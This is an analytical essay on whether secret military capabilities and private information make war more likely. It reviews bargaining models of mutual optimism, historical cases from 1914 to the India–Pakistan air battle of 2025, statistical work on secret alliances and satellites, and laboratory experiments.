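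A state may reveal a secret weapon in three situations. In the first, the state is much stronger than a rival that underestimates it, and it reveals the weapon instead of applying direct military pressure. In the second, the two sides are about equally strong, but the rival is taking reckless risks, and the state reveals the weapon to make the rival reconsider. In the third, the state's forces have performed badly in another war, and it reveals the weapon to restore its reputation.

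The first situation partly reconciles the model with Lewis's scepticism, because the two studies compare disclosure with different alternatives. Lewis asks whether disclosure is worth the loss of secrecy, while Jensen and colleagues often compare it with sending more ships and aircraft towards the rival. Giving up a secret may well be better than a large deployment that leads to shooting. Jensen and colleagues also make it a condition that the rival notices the disclosure and revises its estimate, and Lewis thinks this step is the most likely to go wrong.

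The study's argument about the second situation is less convincing. It draws on prospect theory, which holds that people who believe they are losing become more willing to gamble. Evidence that the odds are worse than they thought might make such leaders cautious, but it might also confirm that they are losing and make them gamble more. The study describes its model without equations, so it is hard to tell what assumptions rule this out.

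Based on the third situation, the study predicts that Russia will show off new weapons more often than the United States, because Russia has performed poorly in Ukraine. But Vladimir Putin announced Russia's "super weapons" in 2018, before the full-scale invasion, so poor performance there cannot be the only motive. If states do reveal weapons to make up for weakness, their rivals should treat a sudden display as a possible sign of trouble, which would make disclosure less useful to strong states.

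### The American announcement of October 1961

Disclosure can also provoke a rival unintentionally. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev spent years boasting about his missiles, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. By 1961, reconnaissance satellites had helped to show that it had very few missiles able to reach the United States. On 21 October that year, during the Berlin crisis, the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

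The speech therefore mainly revealed what the United States knew. Soviet leaders already knew how few long-range missiles they had, but now they learned that Washington knew too and was willing to say so in public, which made their bluff much less useful. In the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which led to the Cuban missile crisis that October.

The speech may have helped cause that decision, because it made Soviet weakness public and shorter-range missiles in Cuba were a quick way to threaten more American targets. The main alternative explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, where a US-backed force had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro in April 1961. In his memoirs, Khrushchev emphasises the defence of Cuba but also mentions evening up the balance of power, so he may have had both motives.

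Neither motive proves that the speech changed what Khrushchev did. The Soviet Union would have been behind in long-range missiles even if Gilpatric had said nothing, and Khrushchev might have wanted to correct that anyway. Silence could also have been dangerous, because he might have pressed harder over Berlin if he thought his bluff still worked. But the speech could not have caused him to drop his deadline for a Berlin settlement, because he had announced that decision four days before it. The case shows how disclosure could provoke a dangerous response, but it is weak evidence that this disclosure did.

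The Soviet response was itself secret, which created another danger. According to Air University, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended on 19 October 1962 that the US invade Cuba immediately, and by the next day eight of the missiles there were ready to launch. The Americans had found the missiles but did not know that these eight were ready or that their nuclear warheads had reached the island. It is unclear whether Soviet openness would have restrained the Chiefs, because learning that some missiles were ready could also have strengthened the case for striking before the rest were.

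## False optimism about relative strength

The American chiefs who recommended invading Cuba in October 1962 lacked an important fact because the Soviets had hidden it. But governments also overrate their chances when nobody has hidden anything. If most wars begin with this second kind of mistake, openness could prevent fewer of them than the bargaining models imply, because revealing secrets doesn't correct a mistake that secrecy didn't cause.

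False optimism here means an estimate of one's own chances that is higher than the available evidence or the true balance supports. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that a crisis usually ends in war when the two sides disagree about how much each could get by force, so that neither will accept what the other offers. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera goes further in *Causes of War* (1999), claiming that at least some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740.

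### Why a list of wars cannot test these claims

A list of wars cannot show that false optimism makes war more likely, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Suppose leaders are too optimistic in nine crises out of ten, whether or not they end up fighting. Ten wars picked at random from those crises would have about a one-in-three chance of all showing false optimism, even though optimism had no effect on which crises led to war. A list of wars can still test the claim that false optimism is necessary for war, since one clear exception would refute it.

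The phrase "at least some" also makes exceptions hard to find. Two governments at war have dozens of ministers and generals between them, and a historian who looks for an overconfident one will probably succeed. Knowing the outcome of the war also biases the search. A state that correctly estimates its chance of victory at 60% will still lose four times in ten, and after a loss the estimate will look overconfident.

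Leaders' public statements are poor evidence of what they believed, because they have reasons to sound confident in front of their troops and enemies. Some leaders may also talk themselves into confidence after deciding to fight, in which case the decision caused the optimism.

Blainey's claim can also become circular. If the only evidence that two governments disagreed about their bargaining power is that they failed to reach a bargain, the disagreement does not explain the failure. A fair test would need estimates that both sides recorded beforehand, in crises that ended peacefully as well as those that led to war.

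### Two sides that each expect to win

Mutual optimism occurs when two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than 100%. It can arise even if neither side makes a mistake in reasoning. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of having a secret weapon, and each knows only whether it has the weapon itself. If just one has it, that side wins 80% of the time. Otherwise, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A state with the weapon doesn't know whether its rival also has it, so it estimates its own chance at 65%, halfway between 50% and 80%. If both have it, their estimates add up to 130%.

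If each side believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 5, both expect 60 from fighting, and no division of the prize can give them both that much. If war costs each side more than 15, both expect less than 50, and an even split would satisfy them. Mutual optimism therefore rules out a settlement only when the overlap between the estimates, here 30 points, is larger than the combined costs of war.

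If each side would lose 60 in a nuclear war, as assumed earlier, even two governments that were both certain of victory would each expect to come out with only 40, which leaves room for a deal. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't apply to limited wars in which leaders expect smaller losses.

Only one side has to think it is the favourite, since estimates of 40% and 80% also add up to 120%. The excess can come from one side's mistake alone. In the earlier example, B's secret capability gives it a 70% chance of winning, but A thinks its own chance is 70%. Their estimates add up to 140%, even though B's is correct.

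### Whether a willing opponent should change a state's mind

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between two rational governments, since each should learn something from the other's willingness to fight. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

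Suppose Alice starts by planning to play if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. Bob can reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob will do the same, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only sixes, and if both players have a six, they tie and both pay the fee. So neither of them ever plays, whatever they roll.

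Suppose states A and B can split stakes worth 100 evenly, and war happens only if both choose it. A state without the secret weapon puts its chance of winning at 35% and takes the split. If A has the weapon, it initially puts its chance at 65%. But B would be willing to fight only if it also had the weapon, so A should lower its estimate to 50% if B is willing. War is then worth 45 to A after the costs of war, less than the 50 it gets from the split, so A takes the split too.

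Fey and Ramsay prove that in a wide class of situations, including some in which leaders ignore unwelcome information, mutual optimism alone does not cause war. The proof assumes that war occurs only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can fall back on a settlement at any moment before the fighting starts. They chose these assumptions to exclude every other cause of war and do not claim that real crises meet them.

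Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that these assumptions let a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Suppose B holds a share worth 30 but could get 60 from war. If A could always stop the war by reopening talks, it would keep offering B the same 30 and never have to concede anything, even if both sides knew exactly how strong B was. Slantchev and Tarar think that in reality B would attack if faced with endless talks and a bad status quo.

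They argue that mutual optimism leads to war through the risk-return trade-off, when A is confident enough to make a harsh offer and B is strong enough to reject it. Fey and Ramsay had objected that B's refusal would end A's optimism, since only a strong B would refuse, and that A would then want to make a more generous offer. In Fey and Ramsay's view, war follows only because the model does not let A make that second offer.

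Slantchev and Tarar answer that this objection depends on B having only two possible strengths. Suppose the two sides dispute a stake worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. B could be weak, middling or very strong, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning. A thinks there is a one in three chance that B is middling and a 30% chance that it is very strong. A's best first offer leaves B 15, which only a weak B will accept. If B refuses and A can make another offer, A will raise it to 40, but not to the 65 that a very strong B requires. The refusal makes A less optimistic, but not enough to prevent war with a very strong B.

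### What the later papers add

*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011), a reply to Slantchev and Tarar, compares the dispute to an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch on the light. The light is often on when both are there, but it is also on when only one is, so the presence of both does not explain it. Fey and Ramsay argue that optimism on one side may likewise be enough for war if either state can start one.

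*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) develops the bargaining side of the argument. The secret-weapon example above is a case of one of its models, in which one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. A state with the weapon rejects every offer its rival is willing to make, so war breaks out even when the rival has no weapon. In that case the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning are 35% and 65%, which add up to exactly 100%. War happens because the state making the offer gambles that its opponent is weak, even though it does not expect to win if it has to fight.

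The same paper criticises how Slantchev and Tarar define optimism. They call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the harsh offer, which Fey and Ramsay say makes the link between optimism and war true by definition. In this model, more confidence also goes with less war once A is making harsh offers. The harsh offer leads to war in 60% of crises if A puts the chance that B is strong at 60%, but in only 10% if A puts it at 10%.

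This last criticism applies only when A's confidence is justified. The model assumes that when A puts the chance that B is strong at 10%, B really is strong 10% of the time. In the earlier example, A gambles on the harsh offer whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below two thirds. Suppose the true chance is 80%. If A estimated this correctly, it would make the generous offer and keep the peace. If A were falsely optimistic and put the chance at 10%, it would make the harsh offer and end up at war in 80% of crises.

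*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) models disputes in which either state can start a war and the only alternative is a fixed settlement. One example involves a new weapon such as poison gas. Each state is equally likely to have gas it can attack with, gas masks, or neither. Gas wins 90% of the time against an unprotected enemy but only 30% of the time against one with masks, and all other match-ups are even. A state with either gas or masks therefore puts its chance of winning at about 57%. If each side loses 5 units of value by fighting, both types of state would rather fight than split the prize evenly.

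But only the states with gas attack. A state with masks gains from war only if its enemy has gas, and that enemy will attack anyway. The masked state's decision to attack therefore matters only when the enemy has no gas, and then the odds are even. As a result, two states with masks stay at peace although both are optimistic. A state with gas, however, attacks an unprotected state that estimated its own chance of winning at 37%.

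Fey and Ramsay prove that if war can occur in this kind of model, it can occur even when at least one side is not optimistic. They also find that some risk of war is unavoidable if even one side might be optimistic. If neither could be, peace is possible but not guaranteed. In another of their examples, every state expects to do worse from war than from the settlement, yet under one pattern of behaviour eight crises out of nine still end in war. A state that attacks does so because it expects all but the weakest opponents to attack too, so holding back would avoid war only with the opponents it could most easily beat.

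Fey and Ramsay's later papers are working papers, and the 2019 model does not let a worried state avoid war by making a better offer. Even so, they make a good case that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Slantchev and Tarar are right that it can contribute to war when states cannot stop each other from attacking. The private-information argument holds either way, because it requires only one state, the rival, to be misled by a hidden advantage.

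### Secrets, different readings and bias

A government may overestimate its chances in a war because its rival has a secret capability, because it reads the same evidence differently from its rival, or because it believes what it wants to believe. Disclosure mainly helps correct the first kind of error. If two governments each put their own chance of winning at 65% because each has a hidden weapon, they could reveal the weapons and agree that the odds are even. Disclosure would not help if they had reached those estimates by studying the same public evidence, because they would have nothing to reveal.

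Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model this kind of disagreement in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, rational states with the same information can disagree about the odds because they start with different beliefs about how battles will go. They give the example of two countries that watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions about it.

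The reasoning in the dice game fails in this case. Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play because she trusts that he has seen a good number. If she thought he misunderstood how dice work, she would learn nothing about his roll from his willingness to play. Likewise, a government that thinks its rival has misread the evidence can watch that rival prepare for war without losing confidence.

Differences of opinion are hard to tell apart from bias. Fey and Ramsay showed in 2007 that a model of fully rational states that start from different beliefs can match a model of states that process information badly. Historians therefore cannot tell which is at work from behaviour alone, and need records of how a government arrived at its estimate. Secrecy can also make bias worse, because a minister who wants to believe that the enemy is weak will find it easier to do so if the enemy has hidden the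 evidence of its strength.

The best-known experiment on bias is *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues. In it, 200 people played a computer wargame, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute with another player's country over newly discovered diamonds. Players could arm, negotiate or attack. Before the game, each player predicted their own rank among the 200.

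On average, the players expected to finish in the top half. Actual ranks from 1 to 200 must average 100.5, so the group as a whole was overconfident, though this does not show which players were wrong. Players who ranked themselves higher were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was related to expectations across the whole group but not within either sex, so the experiment could not separate its effect from other differences between men and women.

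The players made their predictions before the game began, so their overconfidence could not have come from an opponent's secrets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bias exists. It is weaker evidence that bias causes attacks, because Johnson and colleagues measured confidence but did not vary it, and aggressive people may also be confident. Unlike national leaders, the players had no intelligence staff to contradict them and no army to lose, though advisers sometimes encourage a leader's optimism.

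### 1914

Records of what governments knew and how they reasoned make it possible to separate, at least roughly, hidden facts from misread ones in the wars of 1914, 1941 and 1973. In all three, secrets seem to have shaped the first battles more than they helped cause the war.

Germany had two important secrets in 1914. One was a 42-centimetre howitzer that helped destroy the Belgian forts at Liège in August. The other was the decision to put reserve troops in the front line alongside regular ones, which gave Germany enough men for a wide sweep through Belgium. The French command expected an attack through Belgium but thought the Germans had too few troops to extend it far west of the Meuse. German secrecy only partly explains this mistake, because French intelligence had obtained evidence about the reserves before the war and the general staff discounted it.

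German planners made their own mistake about Russia. They counted on having about six weeks before Russia could fight at full strength, but two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August. Russia had secretly promised France an early attack, but the railways that made it possible, many built with French loans, were much harder to hide.

The largest error was the widespread belief that the First World War would be short, and secrecy did little to cause it. Officers from all the main European armies had watched the Russo-Japanese War, in which attackers suffered very heavy casualties from machine guns and entrenched defenders. But the Japanese attacks had often succeeded in the end, so many observers concluded that determined infantry could still win. This resembles Smith and Stam's example of states drawing different conclusions from a new weapon used in somebody else's war, except that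 here the future enemies mostly drew the same wrong conclusion.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was less optimistic and had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a future war would be long and exhausting. If Germany had revealed its howitzers and its plans for the reserves, France would probably have moved more troops to its left. That probably would not have prevented the war, since France did not choose to start it. Seeing a better-prepared France might have made German leaders hesitate, but it might also have led Moltke to change the plan.

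### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders knew a good deal about the United States before they attacked it in 1941. It produced more than ten times as much steel as Japan, and its figures were public. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, expected to do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. Japan's leaders hoped to seize Southeast Asia, defend it, and wait until German victories and American weariness brought a negotiated peace.

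Japan's leaders were therefore falsely optimistic mostly about American resolve and about Germany. Washington had not hidden its willingness to fight a long war, and probably could not have proved it beforehand, since the attack did so much to create it. Japan was not very optimistic about its chances in a long war. The case fits Van Evera's rule only because the rule requires just "some" false optimism, and it suggests that a government may fight at poor odds if it thinks the alternatives are worse.

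In 1941 the United States underestimated Japan, partly because Japan had kept some of its capabilities secret. Japan had a long-range oxygen-fuelled torpedo whose performance the US Navy did not understand until 1943. It had also modified its aerial torpedoes to run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor, and its carriers crossed the Pacific in radio silence. But some warning signs were public. British aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto in November 1940. Japan's Zero fighter had been in combat over China since 1940, but officials in Washington paid little attention to reports of how good it was.

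The United States also had a hidden advantage, since it could read Japan's diplomatic cipher. The decoded messages showed that Tokyo had set a deadline for the talks, but not where its forces would strike.

Hidden Japanese strengths help explain the Allied defeats of the first six months. They may also have made Washington more willing to keep up its oil embargo, though nobody can show that it would have made concessions over China if it had known about the torpedoes. They do not explain why Japan went to war, because Japan knew its own secrets and could have judged American industry correctly from published figures, as several of its officials did.

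### Israel in 1973

In 1973, Israel erred mainly by misinterpreting what it could see. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief rested on good but outdated information about Egyptian thinking. President Sadat had decided in late 1972 to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

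The Egyptians kept that decision secret and protected it well. They disguised their preparations as an exercise, and they had massed troops along the Suez Canal so often that doing it again did not look unusual. But Israel saw the troops on both fronts. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in September, and Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria shortly before the attack. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, found that military intelligence had plenty of warning signs but misjudged them because it held too firmly to its theory.

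Israel's expectations about the fighting show the same mixture. Israel knew that Egypt had Soviet anti-tank missiles but underestimated what infantry could do with large numbers of them. It was less familiar with the guidance system of the newer Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and its aircraft lacked good countermeasures. Egyptian engineers used high-pressure water pumps to cut through the sand bank along the canal in hours, much faster than Israeli planners expected.

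Egypt does not seem to have shared Israel's overconfidence. Sadat wanted to cross the canal, hold a strip of land under cover of his missiles and force new negotiations, which required much less than defeating Israel. If the plan had been disclosed, Israel might have prevented the attack by calling up its reserves, or it might have struck first.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

A much smaller conflict provides the clearest recent case of an error caused by a hidden capability. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two air forces fought one of the largest air battles in decades. That August, Reuters reported in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* that Indian pilots had misjudged the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missile. They thought they were safe beyond about 150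 kilometres, roughly the range usually given for the export version. Pakistani officials told Reuters that the missile that hit a French-built Rafale fighter was fired from about 200 kilometres away.

The account is fairly strong because officials from both countries supported the claim that India had underestimated the missile. The exact distance is less certain, and India had acknowledged losing aircraft without saying how many or what type. The visible evidence was misleading, since India seems to have relied on a published figure that was too low for the missile Pakistan had.

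The mistake probably affected how India fought more than whether it fought. India was responding to the killings in Kashmir, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it would not have retaliated if it had known the missile's range. It might have kept its aircraft further back or relied more on long-range missiles. It might also have attacked Pakistan's air defences first, which would have made the opening strike larger and more dangerous.

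## Statistical and experimental tests

To measure how often a hidden advantage changes a government's decision to fight, researchers have to compare many pairs of states, including pairs that stayed at peace. Individual cases like the air battle of May 2025 cannot show this. Researchers also need records of secret strength that exist whether or not the states later fought. Secret weapons rarely leave such records, but secret alliances often do, because governments wrote them down and historians later found the texts.

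### Secret allies as hidden strength

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used these texts in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), probably the most direct statistical test of hidden strength. They treat a secret ally as a hidden capability. Their data cover 24,886 pair-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1816 and 1923. The outcome they measure is whether the pair began a militarised dispute that year, which could be anything from a threat of force to full-scale war.

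*Causes of War*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, describes how Bas and Schub built their measure. They take each state's strength from an index of national capabilities, which combines the state's shares of the world's population, industry and military forces. A database of alliance treaties shows which agreements were secret. For each state, they add up its own strength and that of its public and secret allies, leaving out any ally that is also allied with the rival. They then compare this total with what the state could know of its rival's strength, which is the rival's own strength plus that of its public allies.

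A sensible government would also suspect that its rival had secret allies, so Bas and Schub add an estimate of the secret strength it would expect to face. In a simplified example, A and B each have a strength of 10, and A has a secret ally with a strength of 5. If neither state allowed for secrets, A would compare 15 with 10 and put its chance of winning at 60%, while B would put its own at 50%, for a total of 110%. If each state adds 1 to its estimate of the other's strength to allow for secret allies, A's estimate of its chance falls to 58% and B's to 48%, for a total of about 105%. Without the secret ally, both would estimate 48%, and the total would be only about 95%. A weak secret ally therefore does not produce mutual optimism, because the two allowances lower the total by more than the ally raises it.

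When secret allies were stronger than a rival would expect, the yearly chance of a dispute rose from 2.7% to 4.3%, an increase of about 60%. The estimate controls for the two states' relative power, the distance between them, their types of government and their existing alliances.

Bas and Schub also used a continuous measure, the sum of the two estimates, and found a weaker effect. When the sum rose from 0.8 to 1.3, a large change, the chance of a dispute rose only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Larger secrets may not be much more dangerous than smaller ones once they exceed what the rival expects. But the size of a secret is also hard to measure, because the index counts people and factories and does not record whether an ally would have joined the war or fought well. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

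Most disputes do not become wars. If one in twenty did, the extra 16 disputes per thousand pair-years would mean less than one extra war. The true figure could be higher or lower, because hidden strength may also affect whether a dispute escalates. If the private-information argument is right, hidden strength might matter most during escalation, when one side rejects the other's final terms.

The study also mainly compares having a secret ally with not having that ally, rather than with having the same ally publicly. A secret ally makes a state stronger, and the state may start more disputes for that reason alone. The result is therefore more useful to a government deciding whether to seek a secret ally than to one deciding whether to announce an ally it already has.

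Suspicion may also widen the gap. If governments suspect rivals of having secret allies, they will be more careful even with rivals that have none, which will lower the rate of disputes in the comparison group. Full openness would remove that caution as well as the dangerous surprises, so it might prevent fewer disputes than the difference between 4.3% and 2.7% suggests.

All of this evidence concerns shallow secrets. European governments before 1914 knew that secret treaties were common, and each could list the powers that might have signed one with its rival. The study provides little evidence about capabilities that a rival has never imagined.

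### The Bosnian crisis

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had occupied since 1878 but which still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia, which wanted the provinces itself, called up troops and demanded compensation, hoping for Russian support. Bas and Schub argue that the crisis got worse because Serbia and Austria-Hungary had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved.

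The outcome of the crisis fits their argument quite well. In March 1909 Germany told Russia to accept the annexation or take responsibility for what followed. Russia gave way, Serbia followed within days, and there was no war. Once Germany's position was clear, the weaker side made the concession it had refused for months. But Russia had not recovered from its defeat by Japan and might have backed down anyway.

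It is less clear that the crisis depended on a secret alliance. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed their main treaty in 1879, Bismarck showed it to the Russian ambassador in 1887, and the two governments published the text in 1888. It committed Germany to fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, but it did not clearly cover a war that began with an Austrian invasion of Serbia. In January 1909 the German chief of staff privately assured his Austrian counterpart that Germany would mobilise if such an invasion brought Russia in. So Serbia and Russia knew about the ally but had to guess at its resolve, which makes the crisis a better example of hidden willingness to fight than of hidden strength.

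### Whether the plan for war came first

A state may sign a secret alliance because it already plans to fight. In April 1866, Prussia and Italy signed one that obliged Italy to join if Prussia went to war with Austria within three months, and the war began in June. The alliance strengthened Prussia, but Bismarck sought it because he was already planning a war. If most secret alliances were like this, they would predict disputes without causing them. Similarly, a government may seek a secret defensive pact because it expects to be attacked.

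To address this worry, Bas and Schub held power, distance and government type constant, which removes some reasons why two states prone to conflict might also be secretive. But their data don't record what governments intended. A pact is better evidence if it was already old when the dispute began, or if the signatories aimed it at a different enemy. The Austro-German treaty is more convincing than the pact of 1866 by both standards, since it was 29 years old in 1908 and aimed at Russia.

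The result also bears on Slantchev's suggestion that states keep defensive alliances secret to avoid provoking a rival into arming. If that benefit usually outweighed the danger of surprise, we would expect states with strong secret allies to have had fewer disputes, but they had more. The data do not settle the matter, because these states might have had even more disputes if they had announced their alliances.

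### Whether being watched prevents attacks

If secrecy makes conflict more likely, states that can see more of what their rivals are doing should fight less. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested a version of this claim by studying reconnaissance satellites. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that between 1950 and 2010, countries with such satellites were less likely to be attacked in major militarised disputes. The finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

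They explain it mainly by the difficulty of achieving surprise. A government massing troops knows that a rival with satellites will probably see them, so it loses surprise, one of the chief advantages of attacking first. The country with satellites also has less reason to strike early out of fear, because it can see when no attack is coming.

Satellites could also help an attacker by showing it where to strike. Early and Gartzke answer that satellites differ from most spying because the target can know about them and still be unable to do much in response. A spy's discoveries, like other clandestine advantages, are easier to use in an attack than in negotiations. An advantage that the target knows about and can't easily remove should instead lead to concessions.

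The main difficulty is that satellite owners differ from other countries in ways that might also protect them. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Israel all had nuclear weapons before they had reconnaissance satellites. Few countries had one without the other in this period, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The finding also concerns attacks on satellite owners, so it is not direct evidence that the owners themselves attacked less, which would be the better test of the claim about concessions.

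Satellites also reveal only some kinds of hidden advantage. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that they ended the shortage of intelligence early in the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. Satellites can photograph tanks, ships and missile sites, but they cannot show whether a state has broken a cipher or can track submarines.

Early and Gartzke wrote about the subject again in January 2022 for Good Authority, a political science website, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. They also report a limited test suggesting that commercial satellite images reduce aggression too, though such images were widely available for only about the last decade of their data. They thought Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force Russia would need without surprise, but they accepted that "exposure is not always enough to inhibit aggression". Russia invaded the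 following month.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is one case and does not refute a statistical tendency, but it shows the limits of satellite reconnaissance. Satellite images showed the world Russia's troops, but Moscow could not learn from them how hard Ukraine would resist, and most Western analysts also expected Russia to win. The images also left Russia's intentions uncertain, and the Ukrainian government publicly played down the danger. After the invasion, Gartzke and Early argued that satellites still made aggression less useful because Ukrainian soldiers could see where Russia was preparing to strike. Their argument is about how the war went, and this advantage would help prevent the next war only if future attackers took it into account.

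### Why equal power is a poor measure of uncertainty

Most statistical work on uncertainty and war has relied on indirect measures. William Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) used equality of power between two states as a stand-in for uncertainty, on the assumption that both can guess who would win when one is far stronger but not when they are evenly matched.

This conflates uncertainty about who would win with uncertainty caused by private information. If two governments both know that each has an even chance of winning a war, the outcome is as uncertain as possible, but neither has private information, and the basic bargaining model predicts peace. A hidden advantage can exist even when one side looks much stronger, as Russia did in 1904.

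Reed's measure still has some value, because the same mistake about a rival's forces matters more when the two sides are close in strength. Suppose A has a strength of 10 and thinks B also has 10, when B really has 12. A's true chance of winning is then 45% instead of the 50% it expects. If A has a strength of 90 and makes the same mistake, its chance falls only from 90% to 88%. Equal power therefore makes secrets more important where they exist, but it does not show that any exist. Evenly matched states may also fight more often for reasons unrelated to information, since a clearly weaker state has good reason not to start a fight.

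Third states can also affect whether two rivals go to war. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) argues that considering equal power and uncertainty between only two states is misleading, because two states rarely face each other in isolation and a third may make an even match very uneven by joining in. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) likewise argues that leaders judge a crisis partly by what third parties are likely to do, and that they are more likely to fight when they have inconsistent estimates of their rivals' strength and resolve. This kind of doubt was decisive in the Bosnian crisis.

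Measuring uncertainty directly would be better. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, ask what makes governments' assessments of military power more or less accurate. They try to explain uncertainty and do not test whether it leads to war. But if researchers knew which conditions made assessments unreliable, they could compare evenly matched pairs of states whose estimates were good with evenly matched pairs whose estimates were poor.

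In *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Alam proposes estimating uncertainty from the pattern of conflicts. The method treats the start of a conflict as the joint result of two processes, one of which produces the information problem. Researchers observe only whether a conflict begins, so when none does, they must use a statistical model and other facts about the two states to infer which process was missing. The estimates depend heavily on which facts the researcher assigns to each process. They also risk the circularity in Blainey's argument, which uses the outbreak of war itself as the evidence that the two sides disagreed.

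### Private information in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who knows what. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) varied the players' information and found no significant difference in how often they fought.

The players, students from MIT and Harvard, bargained in pairs over a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents. Player A demanded a share, and Player B could accept it or go to war. War at this stage gave each player 5 points minus a cost. If B accepted, A became stronger, and a war in the second stage would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus the cost. In some rounds A had to keep its original demand, while in others it could ask for more after becoming stronger. Some players knew their opponent's cost of war, while others knew only that it was a whole number from 0 to 4.

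The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* gives the share of pairs that went to war just before and just after the rule about changing demands switched. Each cell below has two figures because half of the groups started with one rule and half with the other:

| | A's demand is binding | A can raise its demand |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of war are public | 33% and 11% | 67% and 56% |
| Costs of war are private | 11% and 43% | 67% and 71% |

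Letting A raise its demand made war much more common, whatever the players knew about costs. Private information had a small and inconsistent effect by comparison. But the percentages match fractions with denominators of nine and seven, so each probably comes from only seven to nine pairs of players, too few to detect any but a large effect.

The design also gave private information little chance to cause a war. Every player's cost was 2, including in the group that did not know it. If player A is bound by its demand and thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, it does best by demanding 6 or 7, either of which gives it an average payoff of 5.4. If A demands 6, only a B with a cost of 0 does better by fighting. But a B whose cost is 2 gets 3 points from war and at least 3 from accepting either demand. If both players calculated correctly and B accepted when it had nothing to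 gain by fighting, there would be no war in the private group, just as in the public one.

The finding does not refute the private-information argument, because Quek's players never met an opponent that was tougher than average. Most of the early wars happened simply because B lost nothing by refusing the offer. In each of the first three rounds, at least two-thirds of the failed bargains followed offers that left B exactly what it would get from war.

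The secret was also about the cost of war, while both players always knew how strong each side was. Fey and Ramsay showed that it matters whether cost or strength is uncertain, and a hidden capability advantage is a secret about strength. Economists have run many other bargaining experiments in which one side knows something the other does not. Bargaining generally breaks down more often in these experiments than in games with open information, though players often depart from the theory's detailed predictions.

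A game designed by the economists Carrillo and Palfrey comes closer to testing the effects of hidden strength. Each player has a privately known strength and chooses to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets a payoff in between. Suppose strengths run from 1 to 10. A player with a 10 will fight. A player with a 9 should fight too, because compromise takes effect only if the opponent also compromises, which rules out a 10, and no other opponent is stronger. The same reasoning then applies to a player with an 8, and so on down, so in theory nearly everyone fights.

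In the laboratory, players often compromised, seemingly because they had not fully worked out what an opponent's willingness to compromise would reveal about its strength. This suggests that war is less likely than in models where fear of the other side's choice makes it almost certain. But in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, players who skip that reasoning would agree to fight with a 5, and some of them would lose to a 6. The same weakness in reasoning can therefore prevent fights when one side can start them alone and cause fights when both sides must agree to them.

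Students playing for at most $45 are also a poor substitute for governments. Quek argues that small stakes need not exaggerate an effect, because people with more to lose may be less trusting. That is plausible for broken promises, but with private information small stakes could either exaggerate or understate the effect. Leaders facing a ruinous war may, for example, make safer offers than students do.

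### What no data set can show

*Rationalist Experiments on War* points out that every real crisis has involved private information. Researchers therefore have no fully open crises to compare with the rest. They can at best compare crises with more and less secrecy, and only where the secrets later came out.

Undiscovered secrets can bias the results in either direction. Chicago Policy Review notes that Bas and Schub may have understated the effect, because their data leave out undiscovered alliances and secret clauses in public ones. Some pairs of states with hidden strength would then be in the comparison group, making the two groups look more alike. War also helps to reveal secrets, which could bias the results the other way. In 1917 the Bolsheviks published the Tsar's secret treaties, and after 1918 Germany and Austria opened many of their diplomatic files.

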